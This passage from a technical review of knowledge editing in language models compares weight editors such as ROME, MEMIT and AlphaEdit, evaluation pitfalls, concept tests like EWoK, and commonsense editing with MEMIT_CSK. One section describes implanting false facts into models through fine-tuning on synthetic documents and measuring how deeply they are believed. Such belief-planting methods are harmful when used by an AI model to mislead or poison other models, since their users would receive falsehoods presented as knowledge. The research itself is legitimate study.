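The researchers counted only successful edits, and only questions about facts the model had known beforehand, to avoid blaming an edit for gaps in the model's knowledge. Even so, average accuracy with MEND, ROME and MEMIT ranged from 38% to 66%, depending on the model and the set of edits. Accuracy on aliases was at least 86.8% throughout. Accuracy on logical generalization was much lower, especially for popular subjects. With ROME in GPT-J, it was 53.8% for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because more facts depend on an edit to a popular subject.

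The edits also damaged facts that should have stayed the same. In GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 37.6% on relation specificity in RippleEdits, which tests other facts about the edited subject. It had scored 75.4% for specificity on CounterFact, which tests the same relation for other subjects, such as the Louvre. ROME's key represents only the subject, so its new value enters the computation for any prompt about that subject.

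*Relation Also Knows*, by Liu, Liu and colleagues, gives the example of using ROME to make a model say that the footballer Marco Reus is British. The edit also changed the model's answers about his wife and other people and organizations connected with him to British ones. The paper therefore moves the edit from the subject to the last token of the relation, in the middle-to-late layers, and adds a term to keep different subjects apart. These changes improved specificity for other facts about the same subject by more than 30%.

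Cohen and colleagues found that putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than editing the weights. On average, this beat ROME by more than 10 percentage points in GPT-NeoX and by 29 in LLaMA-7B. The researchers scored each method only on the edits it had made successfully, so the comparison is inexact. But the large difference in LLaMA suggests that the model can draw many of the inferences when the fact is in the prompt, and that ROME does not provide the fact in a form the model can use in the same way.

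In a sample of ROME's failures in LLaMA, the model gave the old answer in only 20.5% of cases. It avoided answering in 45%, for example by calling the matter a mystery, and produced a wrong answer or unrelated text in 34.5%. The edits therefore often disturbed the related facts without replacing them with the right ones.

### Questions with several steps

*MQuAKE* (2023) tests edited models on multi-hop questions, which combine facts. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should also change. *MQuAKE* reports that GPT-J answered 43.4% of these questions correctly before editing but only 7.6% after the relevant edits with ROME, although the edited model usually did well on paraphrases of the edited facts.

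The *MQuAKE* benchmark needed correction. When researchers insert the edits for many questions at once, an edit for one question can contradict a fact that another depends on. For example, one edit might replace the British prime minister while the answer to another question still depends on the real one. A version of *MQuAKE* from September 2024 removes such conflicts, and the main result hardly changes. MEMIT made GPT-J recall 96.2% of the edited facts, but the model answered only 7.0% of the multi-hop questions correctly, compared with 40.5% before editing. *MQuAKE-Remastered* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) later identified further errors in many of the benchmark's questions and answers and released a repaired version. Small differences between editors on the original benchmark therefore mean little, but these errors are unlikely to explain a gap as large as that between 96.2% and 7.0%.

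One likely cause is the depth of the edit. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* traces how models answer questions with an implicit second subject, such as Texas in a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The lookup for an implicit subject tends to happen in deeper MLP layers than the lookup for a subject named in the prompt. An edit to the early or middle layers can change the answer to "The capital of Texas is" but have little effect on the question about Dallas.

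An edit might have to act at several depths in the model. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) investigates this in GPT-J by editing different layers and by making redundant edits. It separates 240 questions that need the edited fact in the first step from 359 that need it in the second, because the depth of the edit should affect the two groups differently.

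Editors designed for multi-step questions have so far made limited progress. *K-Edit* (2025) reports a score of 14.5% for its method in GPT-J, compared with 9.2% for MEND, the best of the other methods. The relative gain is large, but GPT-J's score before editing was three times as high as K-Edit's.

### How evaluation inflates success

Even the scores for the edited fact itself can be too high. Many studies use teacher forcing, in which the evaluator supplies the right answer one token at a time and checks whether the model predicts the next token. If the new answer is "New Delhi", a model that would have written "New York" still gets credit for half the answer, because it predicts "New" correctly, even if "Delhi" isn't its most likely next word. In a longer answer, a wrong token doesn't affect later predictions because the evaluator replaces it with the right one, whereas a model in real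 use has to continue from its own words.

In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Yang and colleagues retested editors by letting the model generate its own answers, and found that teacher forcing substantially inflates their accuracy. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026), Gu, Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with three recent editors, AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit, after inserting 1,000 facts from zsRE into Llama 3 8B. RLEdit uses reinforcement learning to train a hypernetwork, while UltraEdit calculates its updates without such training.

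They then asked the edited models to choose between the original answer and the new one. The table shows the percentage of new answers each model got right or chose.

| Editor | With teacher forcing | Without teacher forcing | In multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 18.1 | 33.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 79.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 41.9 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 37.3 |

Even the unedited model scored 45.7% with teacher forcing, so that test is lenient. Without teacher forcing, UltraEdit's score fell by more than 31 points. RLEdit still scored 72.5%, but in multiple choice it was only about eight points ahead of the unedited model. With "uncertain" added as an option, models edited with RLEdit and UltraEdit chose it far more often than the unedited model.

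Gu and colleagues call it *surface compliance* when an edited model generates the new answer but does not choose it over the old one in a multiple-choice question. They conclude that the edit has left the underlying memory in place, but the multiple-choice test does not quite establish this. Elhelo and colleagues found that models use partly different components for the same fact in different question formats, so an edit might change the components used for open questions and miss those used for multiple choice. In either case, the new fact is not available in every format where the old one was.

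The edited answers were also easy to overturn. Models edited with AlphaEdit chose the new answer 79.4% of the time, but only 5.9% of the time when the prompt included a passage supporting the original answer. The unedited model also followed such passages, and its share of new answers rose from 33.7% to 88.5% when a passage supported them. Following a passage is not necessarily a sign of weak memory, but even the most successful of these edits usually failed when a short passage contradicted them.

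Facts were harder to change a second time. The researchers inserted the 1,000 facts, replaced them with false ones, and then inserted the original 1,000 again. With AlphaEdit, the model chose 79.4% of the current targets after the first round, 56.6% after the second and 56.8% after the third. With RLEdit, it chose 41.9%, 8.4% and 27.8%. The first and third rounds had the same targets, so the earlier edits must have caused the difference between them.

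### Why edits damage other knowledge

Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, studied this damage in a simple world of 2,048 entities. They arranged the entities in a circle, in three different orders, and defined relations such as "two places clockwise". They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of these facts. It recalled 94–99% of the facts, depending on which of the three orders they came from, and could also infer unseen facts, for example by combining two relations. Its hidden states formed a ring that matched the order of the entities.

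Next they used ROME to move one entity's neighbour to a different place. A shift of one place reduced recall by about 2 percentage points, but a shift of two places reduced it by about 67. Even edits that corrected a mistake reduced it by about 22 points on average. To measure what had happened to the ring, the researchers calculated the distance between every pair of entities in the hidden states before the edit (D) and after it (D\*):

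R = ‖D\* − D‖ / ‖D‖

R is zero if all the distances stay the same. It averaged about 1.8 for shifts of one place and about 22 for shifts of two. Among the corrective edits, accuracy fell more when R was larger, and R accounted for about 90% of the variation. This happens because neighbouring entities share a geometry, so forcing one into a distant position distorts the positions of the rest.

A two-layer model has little room to absorb an edit, so the size of these losses does not carry over to large models. The same pattern did appear in one test on Llama 3 8B, which also represents the months of the year as a ring. The researchers used MEMIT to insert 36 false statements about which month comes eight, nine or ten months after another. The further the false month was from the right one, the more the ring broke up and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test.

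### Whether the damage must add up

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, offer a more general account. They collect a layer's hidden representations for n inputs and find the directions in which these vary most and least. If σ_k is the singular value for direction k, the representations typically vary by σ_k/√n along it. An edit that shifts a representation by c_k in that direction therefore causes a relative change of

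R_k = √n · |c_k| / σ_k

In layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest singular value is about 303 and the smallest is about 0.0000076. Relative to normal variation, a shift of the same absolute size is therefore about 40 million times larger in the weakest direction than in the strongest. If T edits all cause shifts in the same direction, these add up to a relative change about T times that of one edit.

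The formula does not show that the weak directions matter, because later layers might largely ignore them. Ren and colleagues present their theory as a hypothesis that experiments could refute. They report that larger relative changes went with less reliable edits over a long sequence, with rank correlations of −0.86 for ROME and −0.96 for MEMIT. For AlphaEdit the correlation was only −0.20 and not statistically significant. Relative change and reliability both tend to change as edits accumulate, so they could be correlated without one causing the other.

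The practical results are less open to doubt. As the researchers made more edits to Llama 3.1 8B, up to the whole zsRE test set, ROME and MEND fell to nearly zero on every measure. AlphaEdit kept 69.5% reliability (success on the edited prompts), but scored only 8.6% on questions that required using the new facts, such as reversed relations.

Results were similar with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason step by step. After a long sequence of edits, AlphaEdit reached 46% reliability and 7.6% on questions that used the new facts. SCR, which leaves the weights alone and retrieves the new facts into the prompt, reached 90% and 45.3%. The edited model sometimes produced the right next word but then returned to the outdated fact while reasoning. Retrieval makes each answer slower, but it did better than every weight-editing method tested.

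Their selection did not include RLEdit or UltraEdit, which remain stable over much longer sequences. *More Edits, More Stable*, which appeared shortly before, attributes this to a step it calls lifelong normalization. For each edit, these methods take the key that enters the layer and the gradient with respect to the layer's output, join them into one vector z, and calculate

z̃ = (z − m) / s

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation over all the edits so far. The method then solves for the weight change with a penalty on its size.

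Subtracting the mean matters because the gradients of different edits have a part in common. Without normalization, each update would push the weights in this shared direction again. Once the method has a good estimate of the shared part, subtracting it leaves mostly what is specific to each fact, so updates for unrelated facts are nearly at right angles. This removes the condition for the worst case that Ren and colleagues describe. The sum of 10,000 equal shifts is 10,000 times as large as one shift if they all point the same way, but only about 100 times as large if they are nearly at right angles. Normalization also explains the surprising result that edits late in a sequence worked better when the earlier ones had come first, because the earlier edits had improved the estimates of m and s.

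After 20,000 edits to Llama 3 8B on zsRE, UltraEdit had 90.1% efficacy and the paper's own StableEdit 90.6%, while MEMIT had 0.1%. Scores on general language tasks also held up over 30,000 edits. Both UltraEdit and StableEdit use normalization, but it is not enough by itself, since MALMEN, a hypernetwork that also uses it, scored only 3.9%. Removing normalization doesn't always wreck the model. In Mistral 7B, StableEdit's edits had almost no effect without it, and efficacy fell from 78.9% to 39.1%, which is what the unedited model scores.

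Stable edits can also be shallow. In the same experiment with Mistral, the full StableEdit raised efficacy by about 40 points but accuracy on multi-hop questions by only about 7. RLEdit and UltraEdit, which use the same normalization, also performed poorly in Gu and colleagues' multiple-choice test. AlphaEdit did much better on that test but damaged general abilities more as edits accumulated. Part of the stability may therefore come from changing less of what the model knows. Gu and colleagues did not test StableEdit, so it is unclear whether its refinements avoid this problem.

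### Training on synthetic documents

Synthetic-document fine-tuning trains the model on many documents, written by a language model, that treat the new fact as true, rather than changing a single association. For the Space Needle, these might include a guide to Paris, a newspaper article about the tower and a history of its construction. Such documents can supply context that a bare edit lacks, such as whether the tower has always been in Paris.

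In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with prompting and with direct edits to the weights. They used three kinds of test to measure how deeply a model believes an implanted fact. The first checks whether the fact affects answers to related questions, including rough numerical estimates that depend on it through several steps. The second checks whether the model abandons the fact when challenged or asked to examine its own claim. The third uses linear probes to check whether the model's hidden states represent the implanted fact the same way as facts the model already took to be true.

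By these standards, training on synthetic documents often implanted facts deeply, while prompting and direct edits did not. The beliefs implanted by training behaved much like the model's other knowledge. But the documents may already have stated some of the new facts' consequences, so this doesn't show that the model inferred them all.

Synthetic documents worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge about the world. The model could learn to state such a claim, but the belief did not hold up well when challenged, and the probes could distinguish it from genuine knowledge. This may be because a false claim about how the world works conflicts with much more of what the model learned in training than a false location for one landmark does.

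## How physical and social concepts differ from encyclopedic facts

Almost every edit described so far changes a statement about a named thing, such as the Space Needle, Prince or Apple. In the discussion of their EWoK paper, Ivanova and colleagues ask about concepts instead. Isolating "left", for example, would mean finding a part of the model that handles this concept, separate from the parts that handle pianos, people or English grammar.

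### What EWoK tests

The 4,374 items in EWoK cover 11 domains, which range from social interactions (help and hinder) to spatial relations (left and right). Ivanova and colleagues took the domains from cognitive science, and many of them correspond to abilities for which the human brain seems to have dedicated machinery. Each item combines two contexts with two targets:

| Context | "The piano is right of Ali." | "The piano is left of Ali." |
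|---|---|---|
| "The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns left." | plausible | implausible |
| "The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns right." | implausible | plausible |

The contexts are a minimal pair, and so are the targets. If C₁ and C₂ are the contexts and T₁ and T₂ the targets, a model gets the whole item right when

P(T₁ | C₁) > P(T₁ | C₂) and P(T₂ | C₂) > P(T₂ | C₁)

Each comparison is between two probabilities of the same sentence, so a general preference for the word "right" does not raise a model's score. A model that ignores the context scores 50%.

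The items come from templates with slots for objects, people and places, so the piano could be replaced with a lamp, or Ali with Maria. The researchers tested models on five versions of the dataset, each with the slots filled differently.

Ivanova and colleagues tested 20 open models in 2024. The best scored 0.80, compared with 0.95 for people. Models did best on social interactions and social properties and worst on physical and spatial relations.

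The scores also depended on how the researchers tested the models. Besides comparing probabilities, they prompted the models to rate plausibility from 1 to 5 or to choose between two options. Comparing probabilities nearly always gave higher scores. Many models gave the same response to every prompt, which earns 50% under the scoring used. When the researchers stopped giving credit for ties in the ratings, Llama 3 70B fell to 59% and MPT-7B to 2%. A model can therefore have some grasp of a concept and still fail a prompted test of it, so failing such a test after an ablation or an edit does not by itself show that the concept has been removed.

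The 2024 EWoK scores are out of date. Ivanova and colleagues did not test models available only through an API, but GPT-5.4 scored 99% on Snorkel AI's *SnorkelSpatial*, a set of text problems about positions in a two-dimensional grid. The test differs from EWoK, but the result suggests that spatial relations in text are no longer a general weakness of the strongest models. EWoK is still used to test very small models. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) lists it among the nine main measures of BabyLM, a competition to train models on limited amounts of text. Some of these models, including those in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025), still score near chance on EWoK, so there is little point in searching them for concepts they do not appear to have.

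### The piano as a fact triple

The piano item is most naturally written as the triple (piano, right of, Ali), which has the same form as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). The model's weights store the Space Needle's location, but the model never learned anything about Ali's piano, so there is no stored association to find. The model has to take the situation from the prompt, and its weights supply only a general rule about turning. The reasoning stays the same if a lamp replaces the piano and Maria replaces Ali, but if Ali turns right instead of left, the same triple becomes false.

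ROME also needs a subject token to provide the key. At the first "piano", a GPT-type model has processed only "The piano", so the key is the same in both contexts. At the second "piano", in the target sentence, the hidden state can reflect the turn, but it also reflects the piano, so an edit there might only change where the model places pianos.

"Turning left" is a more promising subject. One could write (turning left, moves things in front to, the right), which doesn't mention Ali or the piano. However, this is only one of four rules that belong together:

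| Position before a left turn | Position afterwards |
|---|---|
| in front | right |
| right | behind |
| behind | left |
| left | in front |

If an edit changes only the first rule, so that things in front of Ali end up on the left, they end up on the same side as things behind Ali, and nothing ends up on the right. The edited rules no longer describe a turn. Replacing Seattle with Paris leaves some related facts inconsistent with the edit, but the idea of a location still makes sense.

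EWoK's design suits causal tracing in one respect. The two contexts differ in a single word, so they can serve as the clean and damaged runs without added noise. Ivanova and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which changing the context before the same target changes the model's internal representations enough to reverse its judgment. But the result would need careful interpretation. In the earliest layers, all the information that distinguishes the contexts is at the token "left" or "right", so restoring the state there must bring back the original answer. In later layers, the trace would show how the effect of that word travels through this particular text, but not whether the same components handle left and right in other texts.

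### Five kinds of everyday knowledge

Locate-then-edit works most naturally when a statement has one subject to provide the key, one right answer to replace, one place in the model to change, and a clear scope, so that people can agree which other answers should change with it. Even encyclopedic facts meet these conditions only approximately, because a model can often recall them by several paths. Physical and social knowledge departs from the conditions in several ways. The entries under "one place" are only expectations, because the form of a statement doesn't determine where a model stores it.

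| Kind of knowledge | Example | One subject | One answer | One place | Clear scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical property | Apples are edible. | yes | no | possible | partly |
| Plausibility of an event | A child can eat soup, but soup can't eat a child. | no | yes, if the choice is plausible or implausible | doubtful | no |
| Social consequence | Someone who gets help with a flat tyre feels grateful. | no | no | doubtful | no |
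| Relational concept | left, help | no | depends on the context | unknown | for "left", mostly |
| Ability | inferring what someone believes | no | depends on the story | doubtful | no |

A typical property comes closest to a fact triple, since the last token of "apple" could provide a key. But an object has many properties at once. In *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?*, Forbes, Holtzman and Choi (2019) collected judgments about 514 objects and 50 properties. The median object had 8 of the properties, and the median property applied to 60 objects. "Edible" is therefore one of several good ways to continue "An apple is", whereas "Seattle" has no real competitor as a continuation of "The Space Needle is in the city of". Typical properties also have exceptions. A rotten apple is not edible, and the Venus flytrap is a plant that moves. If an edit made a model treat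 apples as inedible, it would be unclear whether the model should also treat apple juice as undrinkable, or whether it should still say that farmers grow apples.

The plausibility of an event depends on the whole combination of subject, verb and object. "The child eats the soup" and "The soup eats the child" contain the same words, so neither "child" nor "soup" can serve as the key by itself. Researchers have edited such judgments by treating them as a choice between true and false, which makes the answer easy to define. But an implausible event may be impossible, like soup eating a child, or merely unusual, like a child teaching a teacher. How far an edit should spread is also unclear. If soil no longer absorbs oil, perhaps sand shouldn't either, and perhaps soil should no longer absorb water.

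Social consequences also depend on people's motives and expectations. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which taking credit leads to anger and helping with a flat tyre leads to gratitude. Gratitude is the most likely reaction to the help, but someone who wanted to change the tyre alone might be annoyed. If an edit replaced gratitude with anger, the edited sentence wouldn't show whether this person is unusual, the helper did something wrong, or people in general now resent help.

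Relational concepts apply to things that the concept itself leaves open. Forbes and colleagues write one such piece of knowledge as an implication:

fit x into y ⇒ size of x < size of y

Here x and y are variables that can stand for a trophy and a suitcase or for a boulder and a truck, whereas a fact triple has no variables. To edit the implication, a method would have to change what follows for every pair of things, including pairs that never occurred together in training. The scope of the edit is quite clear for "left", because geometry determines most of the consequences. It is less clear for "help", because whether an action helps depends on what the other person is trying to do. Changing how the model defines the word is also not enough. Ivanova and colleagues stress that knowing a concept includes using it in new situations, and a model could produce a new definition of "left" while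 still placing the piano on Ali's right.

Theory of mind is an ability rather than a statement. Suppose Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the room, and Ben moves them to a shelf. Anna will look in the drawer, because she didn't see Ben move them. If she had watched through the window, she would look on the shelf. Each story has one right answer, but the prompt contains all the details, and the weights provide a way to track what each person has seen. A researcher could try to disable this ability, but it is much less clear what an edit would replace it with.

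### What people leave unwritten

The two kinds of knowledge also differ in how often they are stated in training text. Guidebooks and encyclopedias repeatedly state that the Space Needle is in Seattle, but people rarely write down what their readers already know. Forbes and colleagues point out that nobody would bother to write that a house must be bigger than the person who walks inside it. This tendency to omit the obvious and dwell on the unusual is called *reporting bias*.

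Text gives unusual things more than their share of attention, and this reporting bias can mislead a model that learns mainly from which words occur together. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) compared the colours that text gives for objects with those that language models predict, and found that the models' errors followed the bias. Training on images as well as text reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), the bias also makes it harder for models to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

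Forbes and colleagues found a related gap in BERT's knowledge between what text states and what it only implies. BERT was about as good as people at matching objects with the actions people perform on them, such as boots with wearing. Text often mentions these pairs. BERT was far worse at inferring properties from actions, such as that something people plug in uses electricity. People scored roughly twice as high as BERT on that task when the researchers averaged scores over actions or over properties.

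Reporting bias, the tendency of people to leave obvious facts unstated, doesn't always prevent large models from learning those facts. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models including PaLM and GPT-3 for the typical colours of objects, and concluded that very large models can overcome certain biases that come from words occurring close together.

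How often text states a fact may affect how a model learns it. Training on thousands of similar sentences that state a fact directly reinforces the association between its subject and object. If hardly any sentence states that houses are bigger than people, the model might infer this from many other associations each time, and an editor would find no single stored association to change. Alternatively, training might have combined scattered hints into a general component for comparing sizes, which would be easier to isolate. Correct answers alone don't show which of these happened.

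Reporting bias also complicates measurement. A language model's probabilities partly reflect how likely people are to write a sentence, so an obvious truth can receive a lower probability than a surprising event. Comparing the probability of the same target after two contexts, as EWoK does, removes much of this effect, but comparing "The soil absorbs the oil" with a different sentence does not.

### Four tests for having isolated a concept

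To show that some part of a model handles a particular concept, an experiment should ideally establish four things:

1. **Removing the part impairs the concept.** With the part ablated, accuracy on left and right should fall towards chance, and by more than it does when researchers ablate a random part of the same size and kind.
2. **Other concepts survive.** The model should still handle "above", "inside" and "help", and still write grammatical sentences.
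3. **The effect holds across fillers and wordings.** It should be the same for a lamp and Maria as for a piano and Ali, and for "on Ali's right-hand side" as for "right of Ali".
4. **Editing the part changes the right inferences.** A changed concept should alter the conclusions that depend on it and leave the others alone.

An attention head that only carries the word "left" to the end of the prompt could pass the first test, because the model might be unable to say where the piano is without it. But if the same head also carries colours and names, ablating it will damage many unrelated answers. Comparison with other concepts is therefore necessary, and close relatives such as "above" and "behind" are the most informative. Some damage to these would be understandable, since working out a turn involves "behind" as well as "left". Comparisons between whole domains, such as Han and colleagues'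 comparison of physical and social reasoning, are less demanding, because a part that serves every spatial concept could pass without being specific to any of them.

Varying the fillers guards against finding a part that responds to pianos or names, but the test should also vary the starting position. If the piano always starts in front of Ali, a model can get both versions right by choosing the opposite of the direction in the prompt. This shortcut fails when the piano starts behind Ali, because a left turn then puts it on the left. The test should also vary the question format, for the reason Elhelo and colleagues' results on facts suggest.

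The correct inferences after an edit can be surprising. Suppose an edit swaps the meanings of "left" and "right" throughout the model. "Ali turns left" now describes what used to be a right turn, which puts the piano on the side that used to be called Ali's left. That side is now called "right", so the correct answer to the piano item is the same as before. A model that changed its answer would have swapped the words in only part of its reasoning. Answers should change where other facts fix the directions. For example, someone facing north should now have west on the right, and British drivers should keep to the right.

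## Editing physical and social commonsense statements

Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, applied locate-then-edit to everyday statements such as "Soil absorbs oil". They asked whether a model's judgement of such a statement depends on particular layers, as its recall of the Space Needle's location seems to, and whether editing those layers corrects the model's mistakes.

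Everyday statements often have several plausible objects, so the researchers gave GPT-2 a whole statement and compared the probabilities it assigned to "True" and "False". The statements came from two datasets. PEP3k contains 3,062 descriptions of physical events that may be possible but uncommon, such as "A man swallows a paintball". 20Q contains 5,096 statements that people wrote while playing Twenty Questions, such as "Sunglasses block sun".

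### A pattern that appears after fine-tuning

GPT-2 XL judged 51.3% of the PEP3k statements and 51.9% of the 20Q statements correctly, barely better than chance, and causal tracing showed no clear pattern. After fine-tuning on 1,225 labelled PEP3k statements, the model judged 77.1% of unseen statements correctly, and causal tracing showed a pattern. The same happened with 20Q, where accuracy rose to about 74%.

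Gupta and colleagues damaged the subject, verb or object of each statement, one at a time. Restoring the hidden state at the damaged word's last token recovered much of the probability of the correct answer, mainly in the early layers. Severing the MLP layers weakened this effect. On PEP3k, the effect peaked at layer 5 of 48 for subjects and verbs and at layer 12 for objects. For encyclopedic facts, Meng and colleagues had found the peak at layer 15 of the same model.

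MEMIT acts at the last subject token. Gupta and colleagues describe it as changing five adjacent layers, ending at the layer where the tracing effect peaks. Their version, MEMIT_CSK (for "commonsense knowledge"), also tries the last token of the verb and of the object, and it considers more ranges of layers. In their worked example, the tracing effect is zero at layer 1, rises by 0.1 per layer to 0.3 at layer 4, and peaks at 0.5 at layer 5. It then falls to 0.4 at layers 6 and 7, 0.3 at layer 8, and zero after that.

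MEMIT would edit layers 1–5, where the average effect is only 0.22. Layers 4–8 have the highest average of any five adjacent layers, 0.38, so MEMIT_CSK tests them as well. It also tests ranges of three layers and ranges shifted by one layer, then uses the range that performs best on a validation set.

The layers chosen in this way did not always include the tracing peak. For verbs in PEP3k, the best edits were in layers 6–8, just above the peak. For objects, they were in layers 3–5, where tracing had shown only a small bump, far below the main peak at layer 12. Tracing helped narrow down which layers to try, but the final choice depended on how well the edits worked, an approach that Hase and colleagues' results on facts would support.

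### Repairing the model's mistakes

The main test applied each method to the statements that the fine-tuned model got wrong, then measured performance on the whole test set, including the statements it had got right. The alternative to editing was a second round of fine-tuning on the mistakes, which either ran for a fixed number of passes through the data or stopped at the point where it scored best. The table shows F1, which combines precision and recall, for GPT-2 XL.

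| Method | PEP3k | 20Q |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 76.47 | 75.77 |
| Fine-tuning, fixed length | 56.89 | 48.02 |
| Fine-tuning, early stopping | 80.93 | 77.36 |
| Edit at the subject | 84.72 | 86.46 |
| Edit at the verb | 91.90 | 79.03 |
| Edit at the object | 86.69 | 88.09 |

The best edit beat the best fine-tuned model by about 11 points on both datasets. On PEP3k, editing at the verb corrected 88.3% of the model's mistakes and made 7.0% of its correct judgements wrong. Fine-tuning for a fixed length corrected 98.9% of the mistakes but made 55.3% of the correct judgements wrong.

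The comparison does not disadvantage fine-tuning, since the early-stopping version used the test set to decide when to stop. On 20Q, however, the reported lead of 10.7 points also depends on the test set. It comes from editing at the object, but validation favoured the subject, where edits led by 9.1 points. The best token also differed between the datasets, so no single position in a statement is always the best place to edit.

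### What should change with "Soil absorbs oil"

These scores show how well the edits corrected the statements they targeted, but not whether the corrections spread to the right places. To test this, Gupta and colleagues built the PROBE SET from 265 PEP3k statements and 381 20Q statements that two fine-tuned models, GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, had both misjudged. They used GPT-3 to write related statements of several types:

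| Type | Examples for "Soil absorbs oil" | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffected neighbourhood | Rocks absorb oil. Soil absorbs fire. | same answer as before |
| Affected neighbourhood | Dirt absorbs oil. Soil consumes oil. Soil absorbs grease. | True |
| Affected paraphrase | Ground takes in oil. | True |
| Affected reasoning | Oil is liquid, so it spreads over surfaces. Soil is porous, so it can absorb oil. | True |

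If the original statement is false, the affected neighbours and paraphrases should be false too, but the reasoning statements should always be true. The next table gives the results for GPT-2 XL on PEP3k in percent. The "affected" column averages over the neighbours, paraphrases and reasoning statements.

| Method | Target statement | Unaffected | Affected | Paraphrases alone | Reasoning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
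| No repair | 0.00 | 100.00 | 26.51 | 33.64 | 31.13 |
| Fine-tuning, fixed length | 99.62 | 25.89 | 77.75 | 68.70 | 62.26 |
| Fine-tuning, early stopping | 39.63 | 77.09 | 41.22 | 39.91 | 55.66 |
| Edit at the subject | 72.08 | 72.68 | 45.40 | 47.92 | 35.85 |
| Edit at the verb | 87.92 | 58.15 | 46.28 | 37.41 | 31.13 |
| Edit at the object | 75.47 | 57.96 | 43.69 | 43.99 | 34.72 |

Every method that corrected more of the related statements also changed more answers that should have stayed the same, though not in equal proportion. Fixed-length fine-tuning changed the most, about three quarters of the answers to unaffected statements. Gupta and colleagues describe the edits as more balanced. On PEP3k, the edits corrected far more of the target statements than early-stopped fine-tuning, but on related statements the subject edit gained 4 points on one of the two averages, for affected and unaffected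 statements, and lost 4 on the other. The case for editing is stronger on 20Q, where object edits left 84.25% of the unaffected answers unchanged and got 49.16% of the affected statements right, compared with 86.95% and 36.32% for early-stopped fine-tuning.

After an edit at the subject, the model correctly judged 57–59% of PEP3k statements in which a synonym replaced the verb or object, such as "Soil absorbs grease". When a synonym replaced the subject, as in "Dirt absorbs oil", the figure was only 27.75%, up from 21.01% before the edit. Verb edits also carried over poorly to new verbs, and object edits to new objects. This is probably because the edit's key comes from the edited word, so an edit at "soil" often doesn't apply to "dirt", although the two words mean nearly the same here.

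The same mechanism can spread an edit too far. The key at "Soil" is the same whether oil or fire comes later in the sentence. After subject edits, 81.21% of answers stayed the same for statements like "Rocks absorb oil", but only 64.15% for statements like "Soil absorbs fire". An edit that made the model more likely to accept any statement about soil would produce this difference.

The edits barely changed accuracy on the reasoning statements, which was 31.13% before and 31.13–35.85% afterwards. The verb edits, which had the best F1, did not change it at all. Fine-tuning raised it much more in this model, but in GPT-2 Large two of the three edits did better than either kind of fine-tuning. Since all the reasoning statements are meant to be true, a model could also improve its accuracy just by answering "True" more often.

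Some of the items are also doubtful. For the false statement "Furnishings make noise", one reason the model should accept is "Inanimate objects cannot make noise", which contradicts "Computers make noise", one of the unaffected neighbours. Even good reasons don't strictly follow from the edited statement. For example, soil could absorb oil without being porous. The low scores therefore do not prove that the edits failed, but they offer no evidence that the edits changed how the model reasons about soil or oil.

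### Knowledge of soil, or a habit of answering "True"

Since the tracing pattern appeared only after fine-tuning, the early layers might not store everyday knowledge. Fine-tuning could have taught them the new task of labeling sentences "True" or "False", and MEMIT_CSK could then have changed the labeling. All of Gupta and colleagues' measures use these two labels, so they cannot distinguish a change in what the model knows about soil from a change in how it labels sentences that contain "soil".

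However, the missing pattern before fine-tuning is weak evidence for this objection. When a model is guessing, there is almost no correct answer for the noise to destroy or for a restored state to recover, so the pattern would be missing whatever the weights store. GPT-2 XL is also unlikely to have learned enough about the world from 1,225 examples to judge 77% of new statements correctly, so much of what it used must have come from its original training.

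Other research suggests that language models represent plausibility in some form. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) identifies directions in hidden states that separate probable from improbable events, improbable from impossible ones, and impossible from inconceivable ones. A sentence's position along the first direction correlates with how likely people consider the event, and its position along the last with how easily they can imagine it. These correlations make it plausible that fine-tuning connected information already in GPT-2 to the new answers "True" and "False", but they do not show that the model used such a representation to answer.

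The edits could have changed either the information or the connection. Testing the edited model without asking for a verdict could show which. For example, one could compare the probability of "oil" as the next word in "The soil absorbed the" before and after the edit, or have the edited model describe what happens when someone spills oil in a garden. If only the verdict had changed, the edit would be closer to correcting a classifier than to correcting common sense.

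Gupta and colleagues also repeated causal tracing on the repaired models. For statements that verb edits had corrected, restoring the last verb token had an effect of 0.468, compared with 0.200 after early-stopped fine-tuning. They see this as support for the link between location and editing. But the edit had added a strong new signal at that token, so restoring it should have a large effect wherever the old judgement came from. The same problem often limits what a successful edit can show about where knowledge was stored.

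### Completing sentences about people and events

*Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs* (2024) uses free-text answers instead of the two-answer format. Its benchmark, CKEBench, has 15,600 items from ATOMIC, a database of everyday knowledge with 23 relations that cover physical objects, social interactions and sequences of events. A typical prompt is "PersonX about to get married, as a result, PersonX wants to", and the edit should make the model answer "live happily ever after". The source data have only 311 entries on what objects are for and 234 on where they are, compared with 19,441 on what people are like, so the overall scores probably reflect social knowledge more than physical knowledge.

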